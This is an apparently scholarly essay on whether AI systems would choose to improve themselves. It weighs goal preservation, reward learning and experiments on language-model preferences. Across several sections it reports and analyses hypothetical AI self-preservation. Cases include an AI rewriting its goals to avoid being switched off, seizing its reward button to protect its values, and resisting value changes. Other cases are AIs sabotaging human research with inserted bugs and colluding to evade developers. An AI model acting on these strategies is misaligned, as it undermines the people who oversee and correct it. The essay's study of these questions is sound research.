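Salib's pause makes sense if the system can use the time to improve its odds. Suppose 10 hours of work on goal preservation would raise the chance of keeping the goal from 70% to 95%. Studying first and then upgrading is worth 0.95 × 1.5 × 170, or about 242 units, which is more than either upgrading immediately or never upgrading. If the work took more than about 40 hours, the system should never upgrade. Whether the system should pause, and for how long, therefore depends on how hard alignment is, how much the upgrade offers and how long the system expects to run, so the general claim that alignment is hard isn't enough to answer either question.

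A system may also be aware of the risk and fail to act on it. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could accurately model how self-modification would change it and still choose by the ignorant method, which doesn't use that knowledge. A language model's explanation of why a successor might be dangerous shows that the model knows the argument, but is weaker evidence of how it would choose.

A system that doesn't know self-improvement could change its goals may improve itself without hesitation. Salib accepts that this could happen if the ability to self-improve comes before awareness of the risk, which is the first order in his table, but he expects the system to stop once it notices the danger. He considers that order unlikely because he thinks self-improvement requires more understanding than awareness of the risk does. But systems that improve by trial, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine,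 can become more capable without considering whether their goals would survive, and his prediction doesn't cover them.

### Safer kinds of upgrade

The danger also varies with the kind of upgrade. Running the same program on faster hardware needn't involve any new training, so there are fewer opportunities for the goal to change. Salib agrees that the risk is relatively low, but objects that an AI might have to do something as conspicuous as building a semiconductor factory, which would give people a chance to stop it. He adds that great speed could change a system's priorities, since a simulated human brain running thousands of times faster than normal might struggle to cope with a world that seemed almost motionless.

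Neither objection applies to modest improvements. A system could rent more processors without building a factory, and a chess robot that searches twice as many positions can still rank the results the same way. Extra search reliably wins more chess games, but other goals might require new knowledge or methods that speed alone doesn't provide.

Making exact copies also avoids retraining, but Salib argues that a learned goal will usually refer to the system that has it, because training rewards a system for what it does itself. If the original wants to maximise the amount of metal it bends, its copy will want to maximise the amount the copy bends. He also points out that large groups, such as companies and governments, often behave in ways that none of their members intended.

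This is a serious problem for a system with a self-centred goal, but less serious for one whose goal counts the combined results of all its copies. For example, a robot whose goal is as many wins as possible for any machine running its program gains from every copy. Even a self-centred system could use copies that shut down after finishing a task, if it could enforce that limit. The copies would have to accept being shut down or be unable to prevent it, even though they would be as clever as the original.

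Another strategy is to make small changes, test each one and reverse any that affect the goal. But a successor would judge the reversal by whatever goal it now has. If it now prefers draughts, it would see restoring the chess program as a mistake. The original therefore has to keep an unmodified copy in charge of the decision, and that copy must be able to overrule a more capable system.

The original system must also notice if an upgrade changes its goal. Suppose an upgrade makes the system act on a different goal in one situation out of every thousand. If the original tests the successor in 500 situations chosen at random, there is about a 61% chance that it will see nothing wrong. Tětek and colleagues also found that choices that each look almost right can still lead to a large loss later. Upgrading in small steps helps when errors show up quickly and the original can reverse them, but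 the size of a code change is a poor guide to how much it affects the goal.

### Pressure from competitors

A system may also have to weigh the risk of falling behind if it doesn't upgrade. Suppose the system with 100 hours left has an even chance of losing its work to a rival immediately if it leaves itself alone, so that it can expect only 50 units. An upgrade that kept the rival away would be worth 120 units if the goal survived. The upgrade would then be justified if the goal had more than about a 42% chance of surviving, instead of about 83%.

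Salib recognises that such races could lead AIs to improve themselves even if each would prefer that none did, and that people may be in this position already. He thinks AIs might find it easier to cooperate than people do. They might be able to show one another their code, or predict one another's behaviour because they are copies. There may also be few of them at first, and a single AI has nobody to race against. He also suggests that they could sabotage human research, for instance by adding bugs to the code, so that people don't build a dangerous system either.

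Reading another AI's code helps the two cooperate only if the code reveals that AI's goals, and Salib's argument depends on this being impossible for systems that learn. Cooperating through sabotage requires AIs to evade the people who run them. If they can't, they still face competition from their developers' other systems because, as Salib notes, a company is likely to stop running an AI once it has a better one. An AI that expects its developers to replace it with a system that doesn't share its goal has less to lose from creating a successor that might not share it.

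### Goals that a better understanding could undermine

Tegmark raises a different worry, that a system might lose its original goal as it learns more about the world. He imagines an AI whose goal is to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Then it gains a complete scientific understanding of human beings and discovers that there are no souls, so the goal its programmers gave it no longer refers to anything.

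An expected-utility maximiser whose goal involves souls might change its behaviour less than one would expect after finding evidence that souls don't exist. If it still gives a small probability to their existence, only the worlds with souls can affect its choice between actions, so it should keep encouraging church attendance. If the probability falls to zero, it has no reason to prefer any action, including further self-improvement, to any other. Goals that involve souls, meaning or human welfare are less secure than the goal of winning at chess, because nothing a chess-playing robot could learn about the world would show that there is no such thing as checkmate.

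Tegmark also suggests that an AI which understood itself well might come to find its goal banal and look for ways round it. He compares this to people, who use contraception even though their genes evolved to spread themselves. Salib uses the same comparison, but in his account people never had the goal of spreading their genes. Evolution gave them other goals, such as food and sex, which they have kept. Salib's reading seems the better one. If it is right, the example shows how a system can acquire an unintended goal, but not that greater understanding would make a system abandon a goal it actually had.

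### When changing the goal is rational

An agent can sometimes serve its present goal best by giving it up. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe an AI that wants only paper clips and whose programmers are likely to switch it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but they would expect it to break the promise as soon as it safely could. So it changes its utility function to give their wishes as much weight as paper clips, and lets them see the change.

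An AI with the goal of making paper clips could increase its expected output by replacing that goal, as some invented figures show. Suppose it would make 1,000 paper clips if nobody switched it off, but there is an 80% chance that somebody will do so before it makes any. Its expected output is 200. With the new utility function it would make only 600, but the chance of being switched off would fall to 5%, so its expected output would rise to 570.

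Bargaining can also give an agent a reason to change its goal. If two agents have to divide $100 and will get nothing unless they agree, an agent that visibly hates receiving less than $80 may get $80, though two such agents would get nothing. An agent might also make itself hate giving in to blackmail, so that nobody has a reason to blackmail it.

An agent does not always benefit from making itself trustworthy. Miller and colleagues give the example of an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if they can't tell which it is. If the agent can't lie, attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. Suppose the agent loses 100 points if the castle is destroyed and 30 if the fields are raided. An agent known to be honest then loses 50 on average, while one known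 to lie loses 30.

Miller and colleagues identify three conditions that cover most cases where an agent would change its utility function. The agent expects the change to produce better results by its old utility function, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe the change. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to change its goal to influence others. But if many equally matched AIs are fighting to survive, each might have to give up almost all of its original goal to attract allies.

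A series of goal changes can each make sense to an agent at the time and still leave it opposed to what it originally wanted. Suppose a paper-clip maker and a thumbtack maker agree to value both products equally. If a powerful newcomer that loves thumbtacks and hates paper clips then threatens war, both might agree to adopt its goal, because by their current standard the extra thumbtacks make up for the missing paper clips. The paper-clip maker would then hate paper clips, which were all it originally wanted. It could have prevented this by making itself unwilling to accept any later change that was a loss by its original goal, but a partner would then have had less reason to trust it.

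These cases show that the sixth premise is slightly too strong. A system needs a successor that will do more for the original goal than it would itself, but the successor need not have the same goal. A chess robot could reasonably accept a successor that cared about prize money if winning at chess were the only way to earn it, though the arrangement would last only as long as that remained true.

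### The timing objection

The philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler argue that means-end rationality, which requires an agent to take suitable means to the ends it has, does not require it to keep those ends.

The objection is that when an agent drops its goal, there seems to be no time at which it has an end and neglects the means to it. If the chess robot drops its goal at noon, it can't be irrational in the afternoon for failing to pursue a goal it no longer has. Before noon it had the goal of winning and was presumably playing well. People can also give up an ambition without being irrational, even though giving it up makes success less likely.

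A defender of goal preservation can reply that the robot decides before noon. If it chooses to drop the goal, it does so while its goal is still to win, and it can foresee that it will win fewer games as a result. That makes the choice wrong for an agent that maximises expected utility over its entire future, because its present utility function already counts the afternoon's games. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent calculates this way.

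The reply is convincing for agents that fit this description, including Omohundro's robot. It is less convincing for an agent whose goals guide its actions only while it has them, or one whose goals change without its deciding to change them. For those agents, the timing objection also weakens Salib's case for a pause. If rationality doesn't require a system to protect its goals, it doesn't require the system to refuse an upgrade just because it might lose them.

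## Whether existing AI systems maximise an objective or seek to improve themselves

The chess robot is a hypothetical system defined as maximising its wins. The seventh premise is that the systems companies build also choose their actions, at least roughly, by the expected effect on some objective. Omohundro argues on theoretical grounds that any sufficiently capable system would end up choosing this way. There is also evidence from how developers train current systems and how those systems behave.

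### From circular preferences to a utility function

In his 2008 talk, Omohundro claims that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would converge on the same design, whether its makers started with neural networks, theorem provers or something else. He relies on a theorem from economics, under which others can exploit any agent that does not behave as if it maximises expected utility. An exploited agent loses resources and, by its own standards, gets nothing in return.

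His simplest example is a circular preference. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay $10 to move to a city it prefers. If it starts in Chicago, it will move to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago, paying $10 each time. It is now $30 poorer and willing to go round again. No utility function over the three cities fits these preferences, because each city's utility would have to be higher than itself.

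Omohundro thinks that economic competition and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that rivals are currently exploiting, while a system that can examine and rewrite itself could look for the rest. He expects it to eliminate every irrationality it finds, "if it is not too expensive", and so to come progressively closer to maximising expected utility.

That condition may often not hold. Bostrom argued that an agent which doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by leaving its beliefs inconsistent, and the same reasoning applies to circular preferences. Suppose removing the circle would cost $100 in computing, and the agent has a 5% chance of ever going round it and losing $300 before it notices. The expected loss is only $15, so the agent should leave its preferences alone. It could also adopt a simple rule against paying to return to a city it has left, which would limit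 its loss to $20 without giving it a utility function.

This argument also has a problem as support for the seventh premise. Omohundro's agent removes its irrationalities by rewriting itself, so it already improves itself, and it already treats wasted money as a loss. The argument could show that a self-improving system would become more like a maximiser, but not that a system without goals would start improving itself. Developers might remove the irrationalities instead, since customers would not pay for software that booked circular trips, but they would have little reason to correct mistakes that cause no losses.

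Behaving "as if" one maximises utility is also a very weak condition unless something limits what the utility function can refer to. The agent that drives in circles, for example, behaves as if it were maximising the number of trips it takes. To predict whether a system will improve itself, we need to know that it has fairly stable preferences that carry over between situations and guide what it does.

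### What training rewards and what a system learns

Developers often train AI systems to increase a numerical score. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, a person or program gives it a score called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training a system this way does not by itself show that the system's goal is to get as much reward as possible.

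In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that an AI system trained with reward doesn't necessarily seek reward. Turner, who also led the earlier work on power-seeking, calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. He expects that training will usually produce agents that aren't reward optimizers.

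He imagines a person who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was doing just before, such as recognising rubbish, picking it up and finding the bin. Later the robot becomes capable enough to understand the button. It could press the button itself, but that would only make it more likely to do so again. Its training so far has not made it care about that, so it has no reason to press the button.

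Turner argues that training that selects for reward need not produce systems that want reward, because it selects equally for anything that always comes with reward. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the room, training also selects for reaching red things. If all the rubbish is in a blue room, the robot could just as well come to care about blue walls.

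Some learning algorithms have been proven to eventually find the behaviour with the highest reward. Turner points out that a person who learned this way would cross the world for cocaine if cocaine were rewarding enough. The proofs assume far more thorough exploration than is possible in practice, since a system that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

A chess robot run by a network trained to win might therefore play superbly without ever comparing how many games it would win under different plans. Its developers would have maximised its win rate, but the network would have no reason to give up 100 games for a better search algorithm.

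Turner states several limits to his argument. He later added that it concerns training methods in which the system learns how to act without learning a separate model of its environment. He thinks capable systems may well care about reward to some extent, though not primarily. He also hadn't analysed what happens when developers start with a language model already trained on human writing, as they do with current chatbots.

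Another of his qualifications seems especially relevant to those systems. If a system trains on both mazes and sonnets, thinking about how to get reward could help with both, while skill at mazes helps only with mazes. Developers now train language models on a very wide range of tasks, which could favour a general interest in scoring well. The reward hacking described earlier doesn't show whether language models have that interest, because a system can learn to cheat out of habit as well as from a desire for a higher score.

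Turner accepts that trained systems can have goals. He expects the robot to care about putting rubbish away, and to avoid pressing the button partly because doing so would change what it cares about. In a footnote, Quintin Pope suggests that an AI might take control of the button to stop anyone else from changing its values. A goal that a system picked up by accident could also give it a reason to improve itself. But we can't tell whether a system has such a goal, or what the goal is, just from the number its developers were trying to raise.

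### Whether language models have consistent preferences

Another approach is to ask the systems to choose between outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models pairs of these outcomes, with each pair in both orders, and asked which outcome the model would prefer. They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the answers.

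Models sometimes answer the same question differently, so the method gives each outcome a range of utilities instead of a single number. The range for outcome *x* is a bell curve with mean μ_x and variance σ_x². The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If *x* has a mean of 1, *y* has a mean of 0 and both variances are one half, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

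Larger models' answers fitted a utility function better. Mazeika and colleagues checked sets of three outcomes for circular preferences, as in the three-city example. If a model chose at random between each pair, a quarter of the sets would be circular. In the largest models, fewer than 1% were. The researchers could also predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, and their predictions were more accurate for larger models.

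Two further results come closer to supporting the self-improvement argument. First, larger models valued a gamble closer to the probability-weighted average value of its possible outcomes than smaller models did, as an expected-utility maximiser would. This held even when the question didn't state the probabilities. For example, the value a model gave to a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average value it gave to individual Democratic candidates winning, weighted by their chances.

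The second concerns instrumental goals. The researchers wrote 20 scenarios in which one starting point was more likely than another to lead to a good result (for example, 70% versus 20%). The larger the model, the more closely the value it placed on a starting point tracked where that starting point was likely to lead. This pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities.

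Developers surely did not intend some of the preferences. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, answered as if one Japanese life were worth about ten American lives. This supports Turner's point that a trained system's values can differ from its training objective, although it suggests that those values can be fairly orderly.

An AI whose preferences are consistent at one time may still reverse them later. GPT-4o discounted delayed payments along a hyperbolic curve, as people tend to. Suppose an agent divides the value of a payment by 1 + 0.2*n* if it is *n* months away. It would choose $1,000 now over $1,150 next month, which it values at about $958. It would also choose $1,150 in 13 months over $1,000 in 12, but once the 12 months are up it will prefer the $1,000. An agent like this could plan to upgrade itself next month and then put it off again each month, which a maximiser with a fixed objective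 would not do.

### How well the consistency holds up

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of answers is too easy. If a model really prefers one outcome to another, it should also prefer an improved version of the first to the second. They therefore wrote better and worse versions of outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list, making 100 "ladders" of seven steps each. A made-up example would be a ladder that runs from a vaccine that barely works to one that wipes out a disease.

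They compared every step of each ladder with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A model passed if its chance of choosing the ladder's outcome never fell from one step to the next, so even a drop from 50% to 48% counted as a failure. Across 16 combinations of model and settings, the average pass rate was 59.5%.

The pass rate didn't rise steadily with size. These are the results for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without time to reason before answering:

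| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. This counts against the claim that consistency simply emerges as models grow. However, Ajayi and colleagues note that companies often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

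When asked to compare two versions of the same outcome directly, the models chose the better one about 97% of the time. So a model might have circular preferences, preferring an improved outcome to the original, the original to some alternative, and that alternative to the improved outcome.

The test is strict because a ladder has six places where the chance of being chosen could fall, and one drop at any of them fails the whole ladder. A model that got each place right 92% of the time, independently, would pass only about 60% of the ladders. The test is also lenient, because a model that ignored the improvements would never change its choices and so would pass every time. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest pass rate at 80.1%, also had some of the flattest results. The experiment therefore shows that current models are not perfectly consistent, but most of the curves went broadly upwards,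 and a 40% failure rate doesn't mean that 40% of the models' preferences are confused.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found large inconsistencies when six models put numbers on preferences about flights, apartments and hotels. The models were estimating a person's preferences, such as how much the person would pay, so the inconsistencies are a reason not to use a model's estimates to make choices for someone else. They are weaker evidence about whether a model has preferences of its own.

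### Whether the preferences guide behaviour

A system can rank outcomes consistently without trying to bring about the ones it ranks highest. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by asking models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option they had ranked highest a little over 60% of the time. Their answers were related to their rankings, but they often named something they had ranked lower, and their answers had no consequences.

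Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models write better when an outcome they prefer depends on it. They first confirmed that seven models had consistent preferences. Utilities fitted to some of the models' choices predicted about 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write competition entries, which were essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. Each prompt said that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which the model had ranked high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three other language models judged which piece was better without seeing the promised outcome.

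If the models had been trying to bring about the outcomes they preferred, they should have written better when those outcomes were at stake. The table compares the effect of these stakes with the effects of other changes to the prompt.

| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first produced the better work |
|---|---|---|
| Promises an outcome the model ranks highly | Promises an outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
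| Urges the model to make a strong effort | Doesn't | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls the model "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promises to fund something harmful | Promises nothing | 40.5% |

The first result is close to the 50% expected by chance. Its 95% confidence interval is 48.7 to 53.6%, so the preferred outcomes can have had at most a small effect. A direct request for more effort improved the models' work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so they were not already doing their best.

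These models didn't seem to work harder for what they said they preferred. This is stronger evidence against the seventh premise than the inconsistencies are, because a person with a few inconsistent preferences can still work hard for what they want. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices are not evidence that a model's preferences motivate it in other settings.

Other possible explanations are that the models didn't believe the sponsor existed, or thought their effort would make little difference to who won. But they wrote worse entries when the outcome would be harmful, so they didn't ignore the sponsor entirely. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid the harmful causes that Zhou and Ackerman picked, and the models may have been following that training rather than weighing consequences.

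### Testing for a motive to self-improve

None of these experiments gave a model the chance to improve itself. The closest results are about models' stated preferences. Mazeika and colleagues scored outcomes by how much power they would give an AI. Models moderately favoured gaining power without coercion, regardless of their size. Larger models were more averse than smaller ones to gaining power through coercion. They were also more averse to having their values changed, which resembles goal preservation. But Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes, and Zhou and Ackerman's results are a reason not to assume that they would.

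*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) reviews work on instrumental goals and describes the empirical evidence for them as limited. Fourie compares AI systems to beds, whose purpose comes from the people who make and use them rather than from the wood. If people give a system a long-term purpose, some means may become necessary to achieve it, whether or not the system has goals of its own. On this view, a reason for the system to improve itself would come from the job people have given it.

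Researchers could test a system directly with the upgrade that takes 20 hours and raises output by half. They could give the system a job and access to the files that determine which tools it has, without telling it to change them. A system that aimed to finish quickly should make the upgrade only if the job would otherwise take more than 60 hours. A system that upgraded itself for every job, however short, would seem to have a habit of self-improvement or to value it for its own sake. One that upgraded itself only when asked would be following instructions.

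### AI research on instruction

AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code its engineers merged into the company's shared software in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

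Both figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in how capable its models appear. It also used its own models to rate who had led the work. The share of code is easier to count, but it doesn't measure how much of the effort or the ideas came from Claude. An engineer might spend a week deciding what a program should do and then have Claude write all of it in an hour.

Even if the figures are right, they measure ability, not motive. Anthropic's staff decide to build a new model, give Claude tasks that contribute to it, and supervise the results. Claude could write every line of code for its successor without caring whether the successor is more intelligent.

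Evidence that an AI system has a motive to improve itself would have to come from behaviour that its instructions don't explain. For instance, it might work on its own capabilities when it had been given a different task, or continue after people told it to stop. Even then, researchers would have to rule out a misunderstanding of the task or a habit from training.

However, an AI system can work on improving AI because it was instructed to, even if it has no motive of its own to do so. If a company tells a system to make the next model score as highly as possible, the system may behave for a while much like one whose objective is an intelligence score. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its programming because its designers set up the process to do that. The feedback that could speed up AI research likewise depends on how much useful work AI systems do, regardless of who wanted it done. So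 rapid improvement of AI by AI is possible even if the seventh premise is false, though not for the reason Omohundro gave.

### Salib's predicted plateau

By late 2026 there was little sign of the plateau that Salib had predicted in 2024 would come once AI systems reached roughly human ability. Claude's share of Anthropic's research had risen sharply within six months, and METR reported in November that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly.

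One possible defence is that AI systems haven't yet reached the level he had in mind, which he defines as being able to do every cognitive task as well as an average person. A single serious weakness is enough to fall short of that. GPT-5, for example, scored zero for storing long-term memories on the ten-part test described earlier.

But this defence creates a problem for Salib's argument. He assumed that AI systems would improve along a single scale, and that anything capable of advancing AI would already be more intelligent than an average person. If a system can lead part of a laboratory's research while it is still worse than most people at remembering things, it can contribute to self-improvement before it reaches the point where he expected the pause.

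The better defence is that his prediction applied only if AIs had a say in whether to build the next model. At Anthropic, people make that decision, so progress there doesn't show what the AIs would have chosen and doesn't contradict his prediction.

The condition also makes the prediction hard to test. A system that writes most of a company's code has some influence over the result, even if no one has given it a say. If current models feared their successors and could act on that fear, one might expect them to refuse the work or sabotage it, as Salib suggested. Claude does so much of this work that it is some evidence that current models don't fear their successors. But developers also train models to follow instructions, and a model working on one small piece of code may not consider what the code is for.

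Current models also may not be the kind of agent Salib was describing. His argument is about systems that pursue goals of their own, not tools that people use to improve AI. "Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers", a later article listed on AI Frontiers' *Peter N. Salib* page, says that language models are unlike the AIs with arbitrary goals in the classic arguments. If so, language models' work on new models neither refutes Salib's prediction nor confirms Omohundro's.

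Researchers could adapt Zhou and Ackerman's method into a more direct test by asking a model to do the same piece of AI research under two descriptions, one in which the resulting system would share the model's values and one in which it wouldn't. Salib's argument implies that a model with its own goals and some understanding of the risk would do worse work or object more often in the second case. If the model behaved the same way in both cases, either it would not be such an agent or the argument would be wrong about how such agents behave.
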